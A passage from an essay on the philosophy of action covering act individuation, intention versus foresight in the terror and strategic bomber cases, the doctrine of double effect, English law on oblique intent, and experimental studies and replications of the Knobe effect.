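Pfeifer questions whether "by" is one-way. A driver signals for a turn by raising his arm, and Pfeifer sees no reason why he could not also raise his arm by signalling for a turn. Perhaps his doctor has told him to raise his arm every hour, and at three o'clock he does so by signalling. Goldman could say that "by" has changed its meaning here. Davidson's own reply is better, because it lets Davidson agree with Goldman about ordinary uses of "by".

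### When did the queen kill the king?

In "The Individuation of Events" (1969), Davidson imagines pouring poison into the water tank of a spaceship before it leaves the Earth. A traveller on board drinks the water when he reaches Mars, and dies. If the pouring was the killing, the killing was over before the ship took off, long before the traveller died.

Davidson accepted this conclusion and tried to make it easier to believe. We don't usually call an act a killing until somebody is dead, because until then we don't know that it will cause a death. But it may already be a killing. The more certain the death is, the less strange it sounds to tell the poisoner "You have killed him" while the victim is still alive. Davidson also cited a critic's remark that the poisoned Hamlet avenges his own murder, among others, when he kills the king, which Hamlet could do only if someone had already murdered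 him.

Davidson changed part of this answer in "Adverbs of Action" (1985), an appendix to the second edition of his essays. In his example, Arthur puts a time bomb in a suitcase and the suitcase on an aeroplane, and the bomb later destroys the aeroplane. Davidson still thinks that Arthur's placing the bomb was his destroying the aeroplane. He compares the act to a man who becomes a grandfather. The man is the same person before and after his grandchild's birth, and may even be dead by then, but we can call him a grandfather only after the birth.

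What changed was his answer to the question "When did Arthur destroy the aeroplane?" He now pointed out that the sentence "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" doesn't name any action. It tells us, roughly, that

there are events e and f such that Arthur was the agent of e, f was a destruction of the aeroplane, and e caused f.

These events happened at different times, so a full answer to the question of when Arthur destroyed the aeroplane would give both times. But his *action* of destroying it is only e, which took place when he placed the bomb. Davidson can therefore explain why it sounds wrong to say simply that Arthur destroyed the aeroplane hours before it blew up, while still holding that destroying the aeroplane and placing the bomb were the same action.

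He adds that the identity now follows from the natural assumption that only one of Arthur's actions caused the aeroplane's destruction. Placing the bomb caused it, and destroying the aeroplane was the action that caused it, so they were the same action. But the assumption is natural only for someone who already counts actions as Davidson does. It will not persuade Goldman, who thinks that Arthur's moving his hands and his placing the bomb are different acts and that both caused the explosion.

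The new analysis also helps with an objection by Terence Parsons. If the man's one act was both a turning on and an alerting, and was of both the light and the burglar, it seems to follow that he alerted the light and turned on the burglar. Davidson answers that the man did something that caused the burglar to become alert, and that this was his turning on the light, so "of the burglar" applies to the effect rather than the act. Similarly, a man can arm a catapult slowly by turning a crank rapidly, because the turning is rapid and the resulting movement of the catapult is slow.

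A swimmer who crosses the Channel in record time is a harder case, since her swim was fast for a swim but slow for a crossing. Davidson can't assign "fast" to one event and "slow" to another. He admits he has no really satisfactory answer, and notes that adjectives such as "tall" raise the same problem for everyone.

Where an act takes place can matter in court. Davidson discusses a case in which a man named Thomas fought with a man named Humphries on an Irish ship some fifteen miles off the Welsh coast. Humphries went overboard and was lost. Thomas appealed against his conviction for manslaughter, arguing that the death had not occurred on the ship and so an Irish court had no jurisdiction. His counsel argued that manslaughter has two ingredients, an unlawful act and a death. The court rejected the appeal, and Davidson thinks it was right to, because Thomas had finished committing the crime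 on board. The legal definition of manslaughter refers to a death, but the death is not part of what Thomas did.

### Actions with their effects as parts

Thomas's counsel was close to a third position, the component view, which Judith Jarvis Thomson and Irving Thalberg defended in different versions. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, describes it as the view that some acts are sequences of causally related events, made up of a bodily action and some of its effects. The man's turning on the light includes the lighting of the bulb and his flipping the switch, which in turn includes his moving his finger. The three actions are different, but they overlap, as a hand and an arm do.

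This view handles several of Goldman's cases well. John's waking Smith and his putting Jones to sleep both include the playing, but the first also includes Smith's waking up and the second Jones's falling asleep. The playing caused Smith to wake up, but Jones's falling asleep had nothing to do with it. Someone turns on the light by flipping the switch, and not the other way round, because the flipping is part of the turning on. The queen has not killed the king until he is dead, because his death is part of the killing.

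The loud "Hello" fits less easily, because the loudness is not a further event that one act could include and the other leave out. Carl Ginet, whose version of the view Ulatowski discusses at length, agrees with Davidson on this point and counts lifting a leg and lifting it slowly as one action.

One objection to the component view is that it makes people's actions include things that happen after they have stopped doing anything. Suppose the queen pours the poison on Monday and dies on Wednesday, and the king dies on Friday. On this view, her killing of him continues for two days after her own death. A defender can say that an action may continue without the agent's continuing to act, as a delivery continues while the parcel is in the post. But Davidson's reason for denying that the killing continued was that the queen had nothing left to do.

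Goldman is not obviously better off. If the queen killed the king on Friday, she had the property of killing someone when she was already dead. If she killed him on Monday, Goldman's view has the consequence he objected to in Davidson's. Pfeifer reports that, on Goldman's account, it can never be correct to say that a person did one act and *later* did another which it generated. This rules out dating the killing to Friday, so the objection about time favours the many-actions view less than it first appears to.

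The component view also counts what happens to the victim as part of the agent's action, so the prowler's alarm becomes part of what the man at the switch did. Most of us would say that the alarm happened to the prowler because of what the man did. Defenders of the view also have to say which effects to include. Ginet uses the description of the action as a guide, so offending someone by voting includes that person's taking offence. Ulatowski objects that Ginet has not explained clearly enough when several things a person does make up one larger action and when they are separate.

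### Asking people to count

Goldman wanted his theory to capture what people ordinarily mean by an act, but he did not ask them. Ulatowski asked 75 students in introductory philosophy classes, randomly divided into two groups. Each group received a version of Anscombe's story about the regular pumper, here called Smith. In both versions, Smith learns what is in the water and says that he just wants his pay. In one, the water contains a deadly poison and the people in the house die. In the other, it contains an antibiotic that saves them from a severe infection.

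The students then had to say whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants, or distinct from it. Sixty-one per cent of those who read about the poison said they were the same thing, while 87 per cent of those who read about the antibiotic said they were distinct. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (χ² = 17.6, p < .001).

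Ulatowski concludes that no single way of counting actions fits what people say about all the cases. This is striking, because the pumping is the same in each story. But the students may not have been counting actions. Those who said that the pumping and the poisoning were the same thing may have meant that Smith can't escape blame by saying he was only pumping, while those who said that the pumping and the saving were distinct may have meant that he deserves no credit. "The same thing" is also ambiguous, since operating a pump is not the same *kind* of thing as saving a life.

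Ulatowski also reports a preliminary study about the timing of actions. A city council member votes in a closed session on whether to allow the sale of handguns to minors, and citizens learn of his vote a week later. In the first version he votes for the proposal, and participants tended to agree that he offended the citizens at the time of the vote (a mean of 5.0). In the second he votes against it, and participants tended not to agree that he excited the citizens at the time of the vote (2.75). Ulatowski does not give the number of participants or the scale. The statement printed for the second version also has the man exciting the citizens "when he votes for the proposal", although in that story he votes against it. If participants read those words, they had good reason to disagree whatever they thought about the timing.

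Ulatowski (2012), in *Act Individuation*, again found that people's answers vary with whether the outcome is good or bad, and he develops the idea in a book, *The Identities of Action* (2026). According to the abstract in Bauer (2026), in *Call*, the book argues that bad consequences belong to the act, while good ones are separate from it. That is a plausible account of how people talk about blame and credit. As a theory of what actions are, it would mean that whether the man at the pump did one thing or two could depend on whether we are glad about the result. Maher, in *Action individuation*, also appeals to norms, but he distinguishes actions by what licenses them and what they license, not by whether their outcomes are good or bad.

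### What depends on the count

Ginet thinks that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depends on how we count actions, and that the dispute is largely verbal. Some legal questions look like exceptions. Pfeifer quotes Monroe Beardsley on a newspaper report about a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar in Wildwood, New Jersey. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing one with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two weapon offenses could each deserve a punishment if they were not two actions.

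But a legislature can define two offences so that one act meets both definitions, and we can ask whether it is fair to punish someone twice for that act. Goldman's way of counting acts would not answer that question, because on his view the woman also performed the separate acts of possessing a weapon outside a bar and possessing one in New Jersey, and nobody thinks she should serve seven years for each.

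All three views can explain why the man at the switch had a reason for turning on the light but none for alerting the prowler. Because Davidson holds the one-action view, he also has to claim that "his reason for" creates an intensional context, and he uses C1 to determine which descriptions a reason fits.

Goldman can say more simply that the man performed two acts and had a reason for only one. But he has to explain how the man came to do something he had no reason for, and he answers that flipping the switch generated it. He also needs a way to tell which of the generated acts the man did intentionally. If a faulty switch sets the house on fire, flipping it generates setting the house on fire just as it generates turning on the light. To distinguish the two, Goldman has to mention what the man wanted and what he believed his act would do, as C1 does.

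On the component view, alerting the prowler includes the prowler's alarm, while turning on the light does not, and the man's wish for light has no bearing on the alarm. This works for the man who doesn't know about the prowler, but it doesn't distinguish a man who flips the switch to scare the prowler away from one who knows the light will scare him but only wants to read. In both cases the alerting has the same parts, a movement of the finger, a light and a frightened prowler. Only the first man alerts the prowler in order to get rid of him, and we again have to mention the men's reasons to tell them apart.

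The Hamlet case is harder for anyone who hopes to avoid talk of descriptions by counting more actions. Hamlet's killing the man behind the arras and his killing Polonius have the same parts, so they are one killing on the component view. They may also be one killing on the many-actions view. Davidson notes that even Kim does not distinguish the death of Scott from the death of the author of *Waverley*, and if killing Polonius is the property of killing a certain man, whatever we call him, then Hamlet had only one such property. Goldman could insist that there are two properties and therefore two killings, though only one man died. Otherwise he has to agree with Davidson that Hamlet had a reason for the killing under one description and not under the other.

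## Two bombers who foresee the same deaths

In the original light-switch case, the man did not know he was alerting a prowler. Now suppose he has seen the prowler in the garden and called the police, and he hopes the prowler will stay until they arrive. Then his daughter has an asthma attack, and he can't find her inhaler in the dark. He turns on the light, knowing it will warn the prowler, and the prowler runs away.

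He still has no primary reason for alerting the prowler, since he would much rather the prowler noticed nothing, but he can no longer say he didn't know he was doing it. It is less clear whether he alerts the prowler intentionally, and whether he intends to. Philosophers usually discuss these questions with an example from war.

### The school and the munitions plant

In June 1940, British bomber crews had orders to identify and aim at particular targets, but by November their orders were to aim at city centres. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, connects this change with two imaginary pilots who appear throughout the literature on intention. Jonathan Bennett discussed this kind of example in lectures in 1980, and Michael Bratman developed it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

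Both of Bratman's pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy. The terror bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children in it and terrorizing the population. The strategic bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant, and he knows that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a lot, but has concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. We can suppose that the same number of children will die either way. In the passage reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says that the terror bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory, while the strategic bomber only expects their deaths as a side effect.

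Bratman explains the difference by the role intentions play in planning. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) considers a marathon runner who intends to get to the track by nine o'clock and knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. Because he intends to be at the track by nine, he works out how to get there and then keeps an eye on where he is going. He doesn't look for a way to wear down his sneakers, or check during the race that he is succeeding. In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2023) finds three roles for intentions in Bratman's later book: they pose the problem of how to do what we intend, they usually lead us to try to do it, and they limit what else we can rationally intend.

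The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when the school is full and which bombs will go through its roof. The strategic bomber may also know when the school is full, but he doesn't need to, because his task is to work out how to destroy the plant.

Suppose the pilots' commanders are considering a landing nearby, which would lead the enemy to evacuate the town before the raid. The terror bomber can't rationally plan on the landing and still intend to kill the children at the school, because there would be no children there. The strategic bomber can plan on both the landing and the raid, and if he is as worried about the children as he claims, he will be glad of the landing.

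The pilots also adjust to different things. If the children run to a shelter across the road as the aeroplane approaches, the terror bomber will aim at the shelter instead. The strategic bomber will keep aiming at the plant, and if he destroys it but misses the school, he won't turn back.

The man looking for the inhaler is like the strategic bomber. He doesn't wonder how to make the prowler notice the light. He could draw the curtains first without spoiling his plan, and if the prowler is looking the other way, he won't keep flicking the light on and off to make the prowler turn round. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* uses a shorter test, whether the act would have failed if the outcome had not occurred. If nobody dies, the terror bomber has failed but the strategic bomber has not.

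Di Nucci asks where this difference in intention comes from. Suppose both pilots believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and they know that they can't do one without the other. They then have the same aim and the same beliefs, and Di Nucci thinks nothing is left to explain why one intends the deaths and the other does not.

The case of the man who flips the switch only to read raised a similar problem about reasons. Bratman rejects the idea that an intention is just a combination of desires and beliefs. He can say that a pilot who could pursue either plan has to settle on one, and that settling on it is a further fact about the pilot's mind. If the school closes for a holiday and the pilot postpones the raid, he shows that the children's deaths were part of his plan.

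Bratman also accepts that the strategic bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only way to weaken the enemy. The two pilots may have been prepared to do the same things and differed only in their options. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the strategic bomber must be a better person. The claim that he did not intend the deaths is unaffected, because it concerns only the bombing he actually carried out.

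### Doing it intentionally and intending to do it

Bratman does not deny that the strategic bomber kills the children *intentionally*. This sounds contradictory because most people assume that if you do something intentionally, you intend to do it. Bratman calls this assumption the Simple View and argues against it with a pair of video games.

An ambidextrous player plays both games at once, one with each hand. In each he has to guide a missile into a target, which is difficult. He knows that the machines are linked, so that if he is about to hit both targets they will shut down. There is a reward for hitting either, so he tries for both. He misses target 2 but hits target 1, through skill and in just the way he was trying to. Bratman's argument then goes like this:

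1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that as well.
4. But he knew that he could not hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that you know you can't do together.
5. There was nothing irrational about trying for both targets, so he did not have both intentions, and the Simple View is false.

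A defender of the Simple View could say that the player intended only to hit one target or the other. Bratman accepts this, but then the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit that target in particular, which the Simple View rules out.

Bratman thinks side effects can show the same thing. If the runner's sneakers are a family heirloom, and he thinks about the damage as he runs, he seems to wear them down intentionally. But he doesn't intend to wear them down, since he has no plan that requires it. Bratman suggests that we use the word "intentionally" partly to pick out what people are responsible for, while we use "intend" to describe the state of mind that guides their planning. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also had responsibility in mind when he proposed to count every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable as part of the agent's intention.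 He said we can't escape responsibility for a bad consequence by pleading that we did not want it. Bratman agrees that we are responsible for such consequences, but he doesn't think we therefore intend them.

On Sidgwick's view, the man who needs the inhaler intends to alert the prowler. Bratman would say he doesn't intend to, but may well do it intentionally, because he knows he is doing it and it matters to him. Anscombe would probably say he neither intends to alert the prowler nor does so intentionally, since she denies that the pumper who only wants his pay intentionally poisons the household. All three can agree that he alerts the prowler knowingly.

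I think Bratman is right to separate the question of what an agent intends from the question of what the agent does intentionally, but his answer to the second is less secure. The three roles give us a reason to say that the strategic bomber doesn't intend the deaths. But Bratman doesn't fully explain when a foreseen side effect is intentional, and he leaves open whether the agent has to care about it.

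There is also an argument that the strategic bomber must intend the deaths after all. He considered the children and decided to go ahead, so he must honestly admit that he decided on a raid that would kill them. Deciding to do something normally means forming an intention to do it.

Bratman accepts that the strategic bomber decides on the whole raid, deaths included, but denies that he must intend everything he decides on. Rozeboom agrees in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation* (2015), and imagines a father who can't both go to a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks he has not finished deciding, because he has not faced this drawback of going. A decision ends deliberation by settling which drawbacks we will accept, while an intention guides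 what we do next. The bomber can therefore decide to accept the deaths without having any further use for them in his plan.

Peet prefers to keep the link between deciding and intending. He proposes that we always intend to do one thing *rather than* another. The strategic bomber intends to kill the children rather than leave the plant standing, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. The terror bomber intends both. This distinguishes the pilots neatly, but "he intends to kill them rather than leave the plant standing" may describe only what the strategic bomber is willing to do, since it still doesn't require him to work out how to kill them.

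### What double effect requires

The two pilots are well known mainly because of the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of bringing about a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). So it might be permissible to bomb the plant but not the school.

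The doctrine excuses a merely foreseen harm only if the good result is important enough to justify it. Plausible versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as he can. If the strategic bomber could destroy the plant just as well at night, when the school is empty, he should do so.

If Bratman is right that the strategic bomber may kill the children intentionally, a rule against intentionally killing innocent people would condemn both pilots. So the doctrine has to forbid *intending* their deaths instead. *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Hills 2007) uses Bratman's account of intention to defend the doctrine, though Bratman said he was mainly interested in the psychology behind it, not the moral principle.

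### Making people seem dead

Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he intends only that the civilians *seem* dead until the war is over, since that would be enough to break the enemy's morale. He foresees that his bombs will kill them, but he says he doesn't intend their deaths and would be delighted if they came back to life afterward. If we accept his argument, the doctrine of double effect no longer distinguishes him from the strategic bomber.

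The British philosopher Philippa Foot had already raised the problem in her article on abortion and double effect. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces the modern debate to that article. In one of Foot's examples, a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the rest of his party behind him, and they blow him up with dynamite. They might say that they only wanted to clear the exit and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought that allowing them to say this would make nonsense of the whole distinction between intended and foreseen effects, because his death is too close to what they admit they intended. Philosophers call the difficulty of explaining what counts as "too close" the closeness problem.

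*The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) gives a quick answer to Bennett's bomber. The bomber plans to make the civilians seem dead by killing them, since he has no special bombs that knock people out. He would welcome a miracle, which shows that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake, but they may still be part of his means. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the same answer and adds that it will not deal with more sophisticated cases.

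The bomber can refine his story by saying that he plans to hit the civilians with the bombs hard enough to make them seem dead, and that killing them is no part of this plan. The cavers don't even need to revise their story. They plan to clear the exit by blowing the man to bits, and they don't blow him to bits *by* killing him.

Bratman's three roles don't obviously show that the cavers intend the man's death. They have to work out how to clear the exit, not how to make sure he dies. If he somehow survived the explosion, they would still crawl out, and nothing in their plan would have failed.

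It also doesn't help to say that blowing the man up and killing him are one action. On the one-action view they are, but so are the strategic bomber's destroying the plant and killing the children, because a single release of bombs causes both results. If being one action were enough, the strategic bomber would intend the deaths too. We need to explain why the cavers have to accept the description "killing the man" even though the strategic bomber may reject "killing the children".

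### Which descriptions must an agent accept?

Fitzpatrick proposes that a harm is too close to an intended means when the means *constitutes* the harm instead of merely causing it, provided the agent knows how they are related. When someone turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track, the turning of the trolley causes the death of a person further down the track but doesn't constitute it. In the cavers' situation, however, being blown to bits constitutes being killed, so the cavers can't intend one without the other.

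This proposal also works for the strategic bomber, since the destruction of the plant causes the children's deaths but does not constitute them. The man who needs the inhaler can likewise say that he does not intend to alarm the prowler, because the light only causes the alarm.

The line between causing and constituting is not always clear, and Fitzpatrick does not promise to settle every unclear case. If the man in the cave lived for a minute after the explosion, we would naturally say that his injuries caused his death, but the cavers' excuse would be no better. Fitzpatrick could answer that the explosion still constituted a terrible injury, so the cavers at least intended that injury. This seems right and may be enough for the moral argument, but he would have to give up the claim that they intended the man to die.

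Bratman gives a reason to doubt that someone who intends one thing must also intend whatever is constitutively linked to it. A skilled basketball player intends to take a jump shot and knows that this will include stopping on his left foot, but Bratman thinks that the player need not intend the stop. Fitzpatrick could point out that the cases run in opposite directions, since the stop is one component of the shot, whereas the explosion's effect on the man's body is all that killing him amounts to. He would still have to explain why intention carries over in the cave case but not in the basketball case.

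The American philosopher Warren Quinn avoided the problem by changing the doctrine. He thought we should ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further his purpose through their involvement, rather than whether he intends the harm. Quinn called harming people in this way direct agency. Bennett's terror bomber intends his bombs to strike the civilians, and he needs them to be struck, whereas the strategic bomber has no use for the children. On Quinn's view, we don't have to decide whether the terror bomber intends his act under the description "killing them". It is enough that he intends it under *some* description that involves the victims, and that this involvement contributes to the harm.

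Suppose the man at the switch wants the prowler to look up so that he can recognize his face. The prowler is on a ladder, and the man foresees that he will be startled and fall. The man intends him to look up, but looking up causes the fall and does not constitute it, so on Fitzpatrick's view the man does not intend to injure him. On Quinn's view, the man still harms the prowler through direct agency, because he uses the prowler's reaction to get what he wants.

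Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify than indirect agency, but not always wrong. Even so, his category includes some acts that defenders of double effect want to permit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends deliberately involves himself in the explosion. Under the doctrine, his death usually counts as a side effect, which distinguishes his act from suicide. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm to him, even if the aim was to save the others. If throwing oneself on a grenade is direct agency but still permissible, we need some other explanation of why.

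Anscombe did not think agents could choose the descriptions under which they intend their acts. In a passage Fitzpatrick quotes, she wrote that the circumstances and the immediate facts about a person's means "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". A man who aims a shotgun at a fleeing mugger's back can't say he meant only to stop him. Similarly, the cavers who put dynamite next to a man's body can't turn this into removing an obstacle by thinking of it that way.

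Anscombe's remark seems to me the right place to start, because it explains what is wrong with the excuses without suggesting that we intend every consequence we foresee. But it doesn't specify which facts are "immediate". The cavers' dynamite kills at once, while the poison in the cistern takes much longer, so the man whom the poisoner hired could claim to intend only the delivery. Fitzpatrick's test seems to support him, since drinking the water causes the deaths, but Quinn's test counts against him if his pay depends on the water reaching the household. It is hard to believe that he has a better excuse than the cavers just because the poison is slow.

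### Oblique intent in the criminal law

Philosophers have not solved the closeness problem, but English judges have mostly dealt with it by asking what the defendant foresaw. Jeremy Bentham distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from those that are only "obliquely" intentional. Lawyers now say that a person has direct intent when he aims at a result, and oblique intent when he knows that the result will accompany what he aims at. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) gives the Law Commission's example of a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't act in order to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

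Direct intent includes the means a person chooses. In one case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. A person can also directly intend a result that is unlikely. A bad shot who fires at someone from a great distance intends to hit him, even if he knows he will probably miss. Oblique intent depends heavily on how probable the result is, and the courts took decades to decide how high that probability had to be.

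In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v. Smith* (1961), a driver killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that it was enough for the driver to have foreseen death or serious injury as likely, and that he counted as foreseeing whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967, so a jury now has to consider what the defendant himself had in mind. In *Hyam* (1975), a woman burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority described the necessary degree of risk differently.

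In *Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords adopted a stricter test. According to the commentary *Woollin*, the decision treated foresight only as evidence of intention, except where the defendant foresaw the result as a "moral certainty". Lord Bridge gave the example of a man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape his pursuers, although Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Lord Bridge thought the man clearly intends to go there. By Bratman's tests this is doubtful, since the man would be just as happy if the plane landed in Leeds.

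The leading case is now the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fatally fracturing the boy's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the intention required for murder if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. They approved a slightly reworded direction from the earlier case *Nedrick*. Under this direction, where a defendant may not have wanted the result, a jury may find that he intended it only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he knew this.

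Lord Steyn said that, in effect, "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That would make Sidgwick's view part of the law of murder, at least for consequences that are nearly certain. But under the direction, jurors *may* find intention in such cases but don't have to, and they might think that a man foresaw a death without intending it. In a later case, the defendants had thrown someone who could not swim from a bridge into a river. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of criminal solicitors, the Court of Appeal held that the law did not yet define intention in terms of virtual certainty. So the English courts have not quite decided whether knowing that a death will follow is the same as intending it or only very good evidence of intent.

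The cavers' argument about closeness won't help them much in court, because they know that the dynamite will kill the man, and a jury may find that they intended his death whether it is a means or a side effect. The strategic bomber also knows that the children will die, so the same test does not separate him from the terror bomber. If only one of them commits murder, it must be for another reason, such as the law of war. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adapted, has separate terms for the two bombers' states of mind. A person acts "purposely" if the result is his conscious object, and "knowingly" if he is aware that it is practically certain.

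The virtual-certainty test needs some adjustment. If the man who wants the insurance money uses a bomb that often fails to go off, it is not virtually certain that anyone will die, yet he seems no less guilty than if the bomb were reliable. In 1993, the Law Commission therefore proposed asking whether the defendant knew that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded in his purpose*. The bomber meets this test because he collects the insurance only if the aircraft is destroyed, and he knows that its destruction will kill the passengers.

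The legal scholar J. C. Smith suggested a further exception. A father throws his child from the window of a burning house because the fire would otherwise kill the child, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. Smith thought that nobody obliquely intends a result that he is acting to avoid. Ashton observes that such examples come close to the doctrine of double effect. They also depend on how we describe the result. The father is trying to avoid his child's death, but he foresees an injury from the fall. Smith's exception covers him only if we describe both as serious harm to the child.

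## The chairman who harms or helps the environment

Bratman thought an agent can bring about a foreseen side-effect intentionally without intending it, but he did not fully explain when this happens. The American philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a public park in Manhattan what they would say about such cases.

### The chairman and the lieutenant

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) randomly gave each of 78 people one of two short stories. In the first, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, which harms the environment. The second story is the same, except that the program helps the environment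 and the chairman says he doesn't care at all about helping it.

People who read the first story rated how much blame the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he intentionally harmed the environment. Eighty-two per cent said he did. People who read the second story rated how much praise he deserved and said whether he intentionally helped the environment. Only 23 per cent said he did. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (χ² = 27.2, p < .001).

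Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people, in case how people think about corporations had affected the result. A lieutenant orders a sergeant to send his squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In one story this moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other it moves them out of it. In both, the lieutenant says he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers and only wants to take the hill. Seventy-seven per cent said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, but only 30 per cent said he intentionally took them out of it.

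Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for the harmful side-effects and 1.4 points of praise for the helpful ones. Those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side-effect intentional (r = .53). Knobe suggested that people are more likely to call bad side-effects intentional than good ones because they are more willing to blame than to praise.

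### Same wants, same beliefs

In both stories, the chairman wants profit, believes that the program will produce it, foresees an effect on the environment and doesn't care about that effect. If an act is intentional only under descriptions that fit what the agent wants or sees as a means to it, the chairman neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally. If foresight is enough, he does both intentionally. Most people give neither answer.

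The chairman's wants and beliefs are related to the harm in one story in the same way as to the help in the other, so any rule that considers only this relation has to treat the harm and the help alike.

Suppose a man turns on a light to read, knowing that it will also shine on the house next door. In one version the light will wake the neighbour's baby, and in another it will help the neighbour find her dropped keys. He doesn't care either way. If people judged him as they judged the chairman, they would say that he intentionally woke the baby but did not intentionally help the neighbour.

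A defender of the simple rules could say that people are wrong. Knobe accepts that ordinary language is not the final authority on what is intentional. Still, the philosopher Alfred Mele, who had held that it is always wrong to call a side-effect intentional, gave up that view after reading an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

A better defence is that the chairman's state of mind differs between the two stories. Most people have some aversion to damaging the environment, so a man who brushes aside a warning about damage shows that his aversion is very weak or absent, whereas shrugging at a benefit reveals much less. The vice-president's words also differ slightly. He says "*but* it will also harm the environment" in one story and "*and* it will also help the environment" in the other, so only the harm sounds like an objection to the program. On this defence, what is intentional does depend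 on the chairman's state of mind, but that includes attitudes that played no part in moving him to act.

### Repeating the experiment

A number of well-known findings in psychology have disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments, but Knobe's finding, from only 78 people in a park, has held up in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,982 participants, who rated on a seven-point scale how far the chairman had acted intentionally. The average was 5.34 for harming and 2.17 for helping, a difference of 1.75 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.70 to 1.80). Knobe's own result corresponds to a difference of 1.45, with a wider interval of 0.79 to 2.77 because he had so few participants. In the same project, an earlier finding that people think a manager more powerful when the line above his team on an organization chart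 is longer shrank from 0.55 to 0.03 standard deviations.

In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues had twenty research teams in eight countries repeat 40 studies from experimental philosophy, which tests philosophical claims with surveys and experiments. About 70 per cent of the replications succeeded, roughly twice the rate the group thought one might predict from similar work in psychology. Knobe's study was among the successes, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

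These studies used whichever participants were easy to find. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) instead surveyed a random sample of people in private households in Germany. Of the 1,152 who read about harm, 90.5 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 7.5 per cent of the 1,143 who read about help said he helped it intentionally. The gap of 83 percentage points is larger than in nearly all earlier studies.

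The gap varied between groups. Allowing for other characteristics, it was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among non-managers. Women showed a slightly larger gap than men, and personality made almost no difference. Schmidt-Petri and his co-authors tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat these differences as suggestions for further research.

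The effect may not be universal. The Iranian study *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect") gave 416 university students eight stories about harm and eight about help, with 26 students for each story. The asymmetry did not appear in any of them. Groups of 26 are small, but a gap as large as the German one would still be hard to miss. The stories were not simply Knobe's, and the Persian word for "intentionally" may be used differently, so it is hard to say whether the students think differently about intentional action or were answering a somewhat different question.

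### Blame, costs, norms and excuses

Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement is part of how the concept of intentional action works. In later work with Dean Pettit, he suggested that people compare an agent's attitude with the one they expect. We make a similar comparison when we call room-temperature coffee cold but room-temperature beer warm, because we expect coffee to be hot and beer to be cold. People expect some reluctance to harm the environment, so a man who doesn't care seems to lean towards harming it. They expect some willingness to help it, so the same indifference makes him seem to lean against helping.

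A case from Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian fits this suggestion well. A city planner approves a scheme to clean up pollution, knowing it will put people out of work, and he feels terrible about the lost jobs. Most people do not say he increased joblessness intentionally, even though he foresaw this bad effect. Unlike the chairman, the planner has the reluctance we expect of him.

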